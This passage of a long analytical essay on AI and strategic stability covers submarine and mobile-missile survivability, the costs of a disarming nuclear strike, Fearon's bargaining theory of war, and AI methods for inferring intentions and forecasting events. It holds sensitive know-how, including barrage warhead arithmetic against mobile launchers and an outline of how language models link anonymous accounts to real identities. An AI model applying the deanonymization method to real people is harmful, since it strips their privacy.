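Wider passages need far more equipment. The gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom is about 800 km across, and matching the performance at Gibraltar would take about 133 detectors, weighing 2.7 million tonnes in total. With 80 detectors, a submarine could pass up to 5 km from the nearest one, and the signal would be much weaker. A line of detectors would show only that a submarine had passed, and a day later, at 18 knots, it could be 800 km away. Hallsjö sees the method as a supplement to acoustic monitoring in narrow straits, and regards his results as an upper bound because they assume that the submarine isn't trying to avoid the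 detectors.

### If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster

Submarines stay in service for decades, so today's detectors are a poor guide to the risks that new submarines will face. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first US Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take ten years.

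*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at today's pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Sensing would already be fifty years ahead of where today's pace would put it when the class retires.

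The factor of ten is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say there is no sound way yet to project how much AI will speed up science. Their most concrete suggestion is that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. They report promising research but no confirmed breakthrough. The benefit would also be limited because the magnetic disturbance from a hull weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect it from only about ten times as far. Someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the ocean.

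If sensing improved as fast as it does in this scenario, a navy could not replace its submarines in time. It would have to rely on quicker measures, such as changing patrol routes, keeping submarines close to home where its own sensors could help protect them, or adding decoys.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large lorries. Most of these lorries stay in known garrisons in peacetime and disperse when tension rises. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals can help to find them. AI could speed up the search, and pictures of the launchers on parade could help to train it.

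An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position if it is willing to use nuclear weapons against the whole area where the launcher might be. As with the lorry in the previous section, that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. If the launcher moves at 30 km/h, the area is about 79 square kilometres when a missile arrives after ten minutes and about 707 when it arrives after thirty. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 3 km (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least 3 warheads per launcher after ten minutes and 25 after thirty. For 100 launchers, it would need at least 300 warheads after ten minutes and 2,500 after thirty. If the launchers drove twice as fast, the areas would be four times as large.

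A launcher's crew can shelter in tunnels or under bridges and move in short bursts between satellite passes. The defender can also cover roads with netting and build dummy launchers, which would cause the false alarms discussed in the previous section. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* uses a qualitative model to study how radar satellites and other sensors could work together. It concludes that simple changes in how crews operate can easily make mobile missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable in the near future.

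### Recent attacks on missiles and bombers

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that two attacks in 2025 showed how much harder it has become for weapons to survive an attack. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next ones. Ukraine hid small drones in cargo lorries and struck about 40 Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. By one estimate, the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

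Both attacks relied heavily on spies and smuggled drones as well as sensors. Israel had prepared for years, and Ukraine for 18 months. Both attacks also fell far short of the success rates in the table above. About two thirds of Iran's launchers survived, and if their missiles had been nuclear, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel. The Russian bombers stood unprotected on airfields, so they were much easier targets than submarines or dispersed launchers.

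CSIS also modelled a US strike on China, which is building about 350 new missile silos. China should currently expect none of its silos to survive, and even a fully loaded silo force in 2035 would keep only two or three of its missiles. China's missile submarines are too noisy to be safe in the open ocean. Its mobile missiles would do better on high alert, but in the 2030s at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

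The article does not conclude that the United States could safely attack. The United States would have to keep about half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and a strike on China would use up too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and US aircraft might not be able to operate there. Thirty 425-kiloton warheads would still devastate American cities.

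### The cost of a disarming strike

In June 2026 Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a country with a large lead in AI might make such a strike possible by the mid-2030s. He lists six things that an attacker must manage at the same time:

- prevent the defender from launching on warning
- find and destroy its missile submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
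- destroy its silos
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons

By Pimpale's own account, better sensing would not be enough, because it would mainly help find the submarines and mobile launchers. He argues more broadly that cost, rather than physics, has kept all six out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. He proposes large constellations of radar satellites, and satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to about 200 m in clear weather. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks would cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the nuclear taboo.

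His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse, and the side without advanced AI could not restore its deterrent just by building more missiles.

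The savings may be smaller than Pimpale expects. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove about 70–80% of the cost of production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale argues, however, that some components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them.

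Interceptors also miss. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If misses are independent, they would let through about 10 of the 30 Chinese warheads in the CSIS scenario. For about a 90% chance of stopping all 30, the United States would need seven interceptors per warhead, or 210. At $100,000 each, seven interceptors would cost $700,000, not much less than a $1 million missile. One cheap decoy that looked like a warhead would double that to $1.4 million, making defense more expensive than attack again. Interceptors would have to become much more accurate as well as cheaper.

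The longer essay concludes that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. The attacker would still need missiles that arrived in under ten minutes, before leaders could order retaliation. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

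### Could the attacker ever be sure?

Much of the disagreement is about whether the attacker or the defender would adapt faster. Pimpale expects the attacker's AI to overcome new countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a defender doesn't need equally good AI, because netting, decoys and faster lorries are cheap. This is another cost-exchange argument, and it seems to favour the defender on mobile missiles. AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of the researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

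A defender would notice most of Pimpale's projects early. Nobody can hide thousands of interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean for long, although he suggests that an attacker might disguise some satellites. Software that found launchers in images a state already collected would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a breakthrough of this kind could leave a rival exposed before the rival knew anything had changed. This seems the most plausible way for AI to create a dangerous advantage, but it would be limited to what existing sensors can detect.

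An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect attacks, consult leaders and send orders to its nuclear forces. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 m underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most uncertain part of the problem. AI could help find weaknesses in these networks, and also help repair them.

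The attacker also could not rehearse the whole attack. It could practise following submarines one at a time, but it could not test an attack on all of them at once, and trying out malicious software on a rival's nuclear networks might look like the start of a war. Simulations would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of closely guarded systems. To show with 95% confidence that a method works at least 99.9% of the time, the attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Even if every peacetime trial succeeded, there could still be launchers the attacker had never known about. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that US methods for estimating the reliability of weapons and command procedures may already give commanders false confidence.

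Leaders may also refuse to use an advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack.

The fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if nobody can carry one out. A government that doubted it could retaliate after such a strike might adopt launch on warning or let lower-ranking officers launch missiles. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's earlier analysis, warns that states worried about their command systems may remove steps from their retaliation process. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that they will take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain, but also raises the risk that a state will retaliate for an attack that never happened.

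## Knowing what others intend

An army takes years to build and is hard to hide, but a leader can order or cancel an attack in a minute, and there may be little for a sensor to detect until the leader gives the order.

Governments also hide their intentions and fake them, as the Allies did before Normandy. Intentions can change when a new leader takes office or the current one reconsiders. Sometimes a government has not yet decided what to do, so there is no decision for spies to discover. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* points out that the Chinese Communist Party has probably not set precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan.

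An actor's intentions also include what it would accept rather than fight. A rival who knows that limit can push right up to it.

### Why rivals fight when both would rather settle

War costs lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree on its likely outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from doing this. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

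p − c_A and p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. It exists as long as neither side likes taking risks and they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

Two governments may fail to reach a settlement because they disagree about who would win a war. If both are certain of winning a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each side 20, neither will accept less than 80. But rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information about weapons, plans or allies. Governments that agree about their relative strength can still fight if one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

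### What it is worth to know a rival's limit

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10, so it expects 50 from fighting. Only B knows its own cost. If that cost is 5, B expects 35 from fighting and accepts any demand up to 65. If it is 25, B expects 15 and accepts any demand up to 85.

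If the two costs are equally likely, an uninformed A could demand 65, which B would always accept. But if it demands 85, it gets 85 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half, an average of 67.5, so it demands 85 and runs a 50% risk of war. An A that knows B's cost demands exactly as much as B will accept, never fights and expects 75. B is no worse off. A's extra 7.5 comes entirely from avoiding a war that would have happened half the time and cost the two sides a combined 15.

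If there is only a 30% chance that B's cost is high, demanding 85 would bring A 60.5 on average, so an uninformed A demands the safe 65 and there is no war to prevent. Knowing B's cost would raise A's average to 71. The whole gain of 6 comes from B, which keeps 15 instead of 35 when its cost is high. The knowledge that prevented a war in the earlier case only transfers wealth from B to A here.

| Chance that B's cost is high | Demand by an uninformed A | Risk of war | A expects, uninformed | A expects, informed |
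|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | none | 65 | 67 |
| 30% | 65 | none | 65 | 71 |
| 50% | 85 | 50% | 67.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 85 | 10% | 81.5 | 83 |

If A doesn't know B's cost, it switches to the risky demand when the chance that B's cost is high passes 3/7, or about 43%. Knowing B's cost is worth the most at that point, but still only 8.6. Raising A's chance of winning from 60% to 70% would be worth 10 whatever B's cost. Knowing B's intentions lets A claim everything in the bargaining range, but A needs more capability to move the range.

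Imperfect knowledge can cause wars as well as prevent them. Suppose the chance of a high cost is again 30%, and A has a spy who reports B's cost correctly 80% of the time. When the spy reports a high cost, he is right 63% of the time, which is often enough for A to demand 85. A now expects 67.7 instead of 65, so it should use the spy. But using the spy raises the risk of war from zero to 14%, because A's demand starts a war whenever B's cost is low and the spy reports it as high.

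### Why B cannot simply tell A

B might try to prevent a war by announcing that its cost of fighting is low. But a B with a high cost would make the same announcement, because it would gain 20 if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made anyway.

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a less determined government would be unwilling to send it. Governments can signal their resolve by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. The most convincing signals are often those that create a risk of war, because a government willing to fight has less to fear from that risk. A signal meant to prevent a misjudgement can therefore start a war.

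In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to give it even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because the question might have made Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

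Even a government with a clear information advantage may be unable to use it to get a settlement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's intelligence service understood Russian weaknesses in the Far East well, and Japanese leaders knew how much their own army had improved. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia refused any real compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to fight. Japan might have changed Russian minds by explaining how it planned to win, but this would have made the plan less likely to work.

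### Reading Japan's instructions in 1921

A government that secretly reads a rival's messages doesn't have to rely on what the rival's diplomats choose to reveal. In November 1921, the United States hosted the main naval powers in Washington to negotiate limits on their fleets. The State Department and the army jointly funded a small codebreaking office, later known as the Black Chamber, run by Herbert Yardley. The US Army credits his team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The team had broken Japan's diplomatic code, so the Americans could read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators.

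Japan's delegates asked for seven tons of large warships for every ten American tons. The decoded instructions showed that Tokyo would settle for less, and the United States held out for six. Japan accepted six after the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify many of their Pacific islands. The final ratio for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The NSA, the US codebreaking agency, concludes that the Americans "out-negotiated the Japanese".

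The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of these ships, so the difference between a ratio of seven to ten and six to ten was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. The codebreakers gained roughly that much on the ratio at most, assuming the United States would otherwise have given Japan everything it asked for. The Americans had publicly proposed about six to ten at the start of the conference, and they might have got it without the codebreakers. The codebreakers' successors also have an interest in presenting the episode as a triumph.

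The conference resembles the 30% case in the example above. Both countries wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, and knowing Japan's limit mainly helped the United States get better terms. Japan kept a powerful navy, so the United States gained an advantage in one deal that fell well short of strategic dominance.

Decoded messages can also show that a government hasn't settled on a position. British codebreakers read Japanese telegrams from the London Naval Conference of 1930. In one from the early weeks, the navy's leaders in Tokyo told the delegates to stand firm. In another from near the end, the delegates told the foreign minister they were willing to compromise. Anyone who had seen only the first telegram would have overestimated how long Japan would hold out.

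### When both sides know and still fight

In the bargaining example, an informed A never goes to war, but Fearon shows that even two fully informed governments may fight if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose A and B dispute territory that yields 100 a year, and each year's yield counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, so the territory is worth 1,000. A's chance of winning a war is 30% this year and 60% from next year on. A war would cost B 200.

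If B attacks now, it expects 70% of 1,000, minus 200, which is 500. If it waits, it can keep at most the whole yield of 100 this year. Next year A will leave B only as much as B could expect from fighting then, which is 40% of 1,000, minus 200, or 200. Discounted to 90%, that is worth 180 today, so waiting is worth at most 280 to B. B therefore attacks, even if it is sure that A would never attack, because it expects a bad peace later.

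Both sides would prefer a deal in which B keeps 60 a year forever. B would have 600, and A would have 400, while from war A expects only 300 minus its own costs. But A could demand more starting next year, and no court could make it keep its word.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. In the earlier dispute, suppose both sides know that B's cost is 5, and that A's chance of winning is 70% if it attacks first and 50% if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 60, and B will attack if A gets more than 55, so no division prevents war. Better information about where an opponent's forces are can make this worse by increasing the reward for a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself, since even the great powers that went to war in 1914 had earlier lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it is more likely to narrow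 the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, US and British intelligence concluded that Russia was planning a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell Russian leaders that the United States knew about their preparations and would respond severely. In December, US officials told reporters that Russia could attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops.

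The two governments then published details they would normally have kept secret. On 22 January 2022, Britain accused Russia of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. On 3 February, the United States warned that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack as an excuse to invade. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded six days later.

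Many of those who heard the warnings doubted them. President Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. France and Germany could see the troops but thought Putin was probably using them as a threat. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde after the invasion that French intelligence had expected that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that it would choose another option. Many Europeans also remembered that in 2003 the United States and Britain had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

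The French were right about how much an invasion of Ukraine would hurt Russia, but they misjudged whether Russia intended to invade. The Americans read Russia's intention correctly, though many US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Knowing Russia's plan didn't prevent the war, and Fearon's theory suggests several reasons why. In the bargaining example, information prevents war because the side making the demand has it. In 2022, Russia was making the demands, and it seems to have badly underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight and how much help it would get. Western governments could tell Putin that an invasion would go badly, but they would have had reason to say so even if they expected him to win. Biden had also ruled out sending US troops to fight in Ukraine, so the main threats were sanctions and weapons deliveries.

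There may have been no settlement both sides could trust. In December 2021, Russia demanded that NATO rule out further expansion and pull back forces from its eastern members. Ukraine had little reason to believe a concession would stop Russia, which had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then seized Crimea in 2014. Putin may have feared that Ukraine would become harder to control as its army improved and its ties with the West grew, as in the example of B and its bad peace. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these reasons mattered to him.

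Fearon's theory also treats a country as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of war. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, although he considers these cases very important in practice. A leader in that position may choose a war that is bad for his country even if he knows exactly what it will cost.

### Rosato's case that nobody can read intentions

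Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers can never be confident that their rivals are peaceful. He summarised the argument in a 2015 policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. An aggressive government has a reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful one may want to look aggressive to deter attackers.

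Rosato also rejects indirect evidence of intentions. A government's goals don't reveal its plans, because a country that only wants security might seek it by destroying its rivals. Democracies have fought each other, and so have countries with similar ideologies. He counts Germany in the First World War as a liberal power that fought four others. Countries rarely make arms cuts large enough to prove peaceful intentions, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. Past behaviour is a poor guide because leaders and circumstances change. Even a government that learned its rival's current intentions could not know what the rival would intend later.

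Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had each argued earlier that a government can reveal its intentions by taking actions that a government with different aims would be unwilling to take. A country that planned to attack, for example, would be reluctant to give up the forces it needed.

Rosato's argument is much stronger for peaceful intentions than for hostile ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival is planning an attack, and spies would find such a plan 70% of the time. If they find a genuine plan, they know the rival is planning an attack. If they find nothing, the chance that it is planning one falls only to 7%, because they might have missed the plan. US intelligence could therefore be confident in February 2022 that Russia was about to invade, although years of watching a peaceful Russia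 could not have proved that it never would.

In a later book, Rosato argues that great powers mistrusted each other even in periods that historians regard as friendly, such as the end of the Cold War. Its chapter *Against Optimism* also rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one, but they can if they are independent. Suppose a clue is one and a half times as likely to appear if a government is hostile as if it is peaceful. Starting from even odds, one such clue raises the chance of hostility to 60%, and ten independent ones raise it to 98%. But if the government arranged all ten for observers to see, they may be no more informative than one, just as 100 dummy launchers can fool two sensors at once. The same problem arises when AI inference methods combine many clues.

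Uncertainty alone doesn't support Rosato's conclusion that conflict between the United States and China is destiny if China keeps rising. In the bargaining example, an uninformed A that thinks B's cost of war is probably low makes a cautious demand, and there is no war. Uncertainty gives governments a reason to arm themselves, but whether they fight also depends on what a war would cost and what they could gain by risking one.

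### How leaders judge their rivals

Leaders have to judge intentions even when the evidence is poor. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how British leaders assessed Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how US leaders under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term assessed the Soviet Union's. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

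She compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. They might look at changes in the rival's military strength, or at actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country or signing an arms treaty. The third explanation, which fitted the evidence most closely, was that leaders rely on vivid personal impressions and their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies rely on whatever they know best.

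British ministers repeatedly used Hitler's private assurances and their own impressions of him as evidence of what he would do. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet intentions. Leaders paid attention to a rival's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood, although a skilled liar can control all of these.

Prior beliefs also mattered, and officials in the same government, with access to much the same information, drew opposite conclusions about Soviet intentions. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's view of the Soviet Union, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were only taking an opportunity. Even after Gorbachev made major concessions, Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed the Soviets wanted to expand.

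Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war until January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, reasoning that the German army would then be at its most efficient. He was right to within weeks. US analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle about Soviet intentions. They assumed certain intentions to estimate which weapons the Soviet Union would build, then inferred its intentions from those estimates.

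Leaders often gave these assessments little weight. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under Carter, said he had to allow that the president might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not. An agency's information advantage is of little use to a government if its leader trusts his own impressions more.

Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence observers used, not whether they reached the right answer, and all the observers she studied came from Western democracies. Still, the outcomes suggest that personal impressions are unreliable but not worthless. They misled Neville Chamberlain about Hitler, but Reagan's judgement of Gorbachev was more accurate than Weinberger's.

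### Plans that change once someone discovers them

An enemy's plan may change soon after it is discovered. Suppose the general with two roads to defend learns that the enemy will attack from the north. If he moves his whole army there and enemy scouts see it, the enemy can attack from the south instead. To benefit from what he knows, the general has to act on it without revealing it, or act so late that the enemy cannot change direction.

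The United States and Britain faced this problem in 2022 when they published Russia's plans. Doing so made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war, but it also gave Russia a chance to change those plans and look for the leak. US officials had mentioned 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. When that day passed without an invasion, Russian officials mocked the warning. Russia may have postponed the attack because the date was public, or the date may have been wrong from the start. An observer would have seen the same thing in either case, because a warning that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm.

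A rival that learns of a leak can also shut off the source. Yardley described his work in a best-selling book in 1931, and Japan responded by improving its codes.

Some intentions are harder to change than others. An army can take a different road in a day, but in the bargaining example B cannot lower the cost of a war just because A has found out what it is. If Tokyo had known in 1921 that the Americans were reading its instructions to its negotiators, it could have sent new ones, but it would still have faced an arms race against a much richer country.

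## How AI infers intentions from records and behaviour

In 1921 the Americans could learn Japan's limit because Tokyo had put it in a telegram. Most plans and preferences never appear in a message like that, but they still affect what people write, buy and do. Researchers use AI to try to infer intentions from these traces. They have mostly tested these methods on volunteers and internet users, who have far less reason than a government to hide what they want.

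### Traits and identities from text

A language model can often guess facts about a writer that the writer never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models Reddit comments by 520 people and had them guess each person's traits, such as age, income and home town. In the paper's opening example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, which suggests that they live there. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the same work. Human readers supplied the correct answers, so the test left out anything that a careful person couldn't work out.

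Traits can help to reveal intentions, though the two are different. The port town's banker could use a dealer's debts to estimate the lowest price he would take, and a model might infer something similar about an official from his complaints about his mortgage. An official would probably post such complaints under a false name, so an investigator would first have to find out who wrote them.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how large language models (LLMs) can link an anonymous account to another profile of the same person. A model summarises each account's posts as a list of identifying details. Software then searches a second set of profiles for similar details, and a model compares and ranks the best candidates. In the most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the links it made were correct. For 1,000 people who each have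 a true match, this would mean 680 correct links and about 76 wrong ones. The best older method found almost no matches at the same level of precision.

An investigator who follows a wrong link will study the wrong person. The method has little to match if someone posts rarely or keeps personal details out of one account, but each detail a user adds makes a link more likely. AI companies would struggle to block the method because every step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

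### Predicting what people will choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict individual choices. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and a new participant's choices so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. It typically gave the option people actually chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models.

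The experiments suit this kind of prediction because people in them choose repeatedly between, say, two gambling machines, for small stakes and with no reason to mislead anyone. But a head of government may decide only once whether to invade a neighbour, and may work hard to look undecided.

Researchers can also ask a language model to answer questions as if it were a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a model each transcript and had it fill in a long social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to the best possible result.

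*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 19 later studies, which compared people with simulated versions of themselves on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Detailed personal data helped the models predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve their guesses of anyone's exact answer.

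The CIA has used simulated people for a different purpose. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Smith and VanderVeen describe war games in which officials play with or against personas run by language models. A simulated minister may raise an objection that the planners had missed. This is useful even if the real minister would never raise it, but the game gives no evidence of what the real minister would do.

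### Detecting lies

AI might help detect whether a leader is lying when he says he has no plans to attack. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, cites a 2025 model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it to be less accurate outside the laboratory.

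General-purpose models have done much worse, even in experiments. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had AI judge whether people in recorded interviews were lying. In one main comparison, the AI correctly identified about 86% of the lies but only 20% of the true statements. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

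Mulligan suggests that an AI system could screen walk-ins, people who turn up at an embassy offering secrets. Suppose 1,000 people walk in and 10 are telling the truth. A detector that correctly classifies 98% of each group would pass about 10 honest people and 20 liars. If its accuracy fell to 80% in the field, it would pass 8 honest people and 198 liars.

Even a perfect lie detector would only help assess what a leader chose to say. A leader who sincerely promises peace can still decide on war later.

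### Forecasting political events

A forecaster can try to predict what a government will do without judging anyone's honesty. AI forecasting systems usually consist of a language model and a program that guides it through research. The model breaks the question down, searches for news and past cases, and gives a probability. Some firms have several models investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can also test different instructions on past questions, using a snapshot of the information available at the time, to see which would have done best.

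AI forecasting has improved quickly. In April 2025, SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. The professionals kept a narrow lead in Metaculus's tournament that spring, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had matched "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records, on its own set of questions.

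On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. He still thinks AI agents are now close to skilled humans, mainly because they can do a week of his research in half an hour. The company's agent read election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travel for another.

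Profits on prediction markets are weaker evidence because the public hears mostly about the winners. A developer at one AI forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, multiplying his money about 55,000 times. In a fair game, the chance of doing this by luck is at most one in 55,000. If two million people had tried, about 36 could have managed it without any skill. Even so, his return may well reflect a good system.

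### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, tested models on 1,417 questions about events in the last quarter of 2025. FutureSearch develops AI forecasting systems, so it has an interest in the results. The models had to research each question using only a set of about 10,000 stored web pages, which dated from before the outcome. This restriction matters because many earlier claims of superhuman forecasting came from tests on past events, where, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, information about the outcome can leak into the research.

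The study measures errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to an event that happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.49.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always the overall frequency of "yes" | about 0.198 |
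| Grok 4.20 agent | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.131 |
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 |

Because of technical failures, the scores don't all cover exactly the same questions. Someone who knew only how often the answer was "yes" could have achieved an error of 0.198 without reading any news, a figure that follows from Liptay and colleagues' breakdown of the scores. The Opus agent reduced that error by about a third, and FutureSearch's system by 40%. These gains are useful, but much remains unpredicted. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

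The models' research affected their forecasts as much as their judgement did. When they all had to work from the same prepared summaries, Opus's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 and Gemini scored best. A government with a slightly weaker model but better information might therefore forecast more accurately than a rival with the best model.

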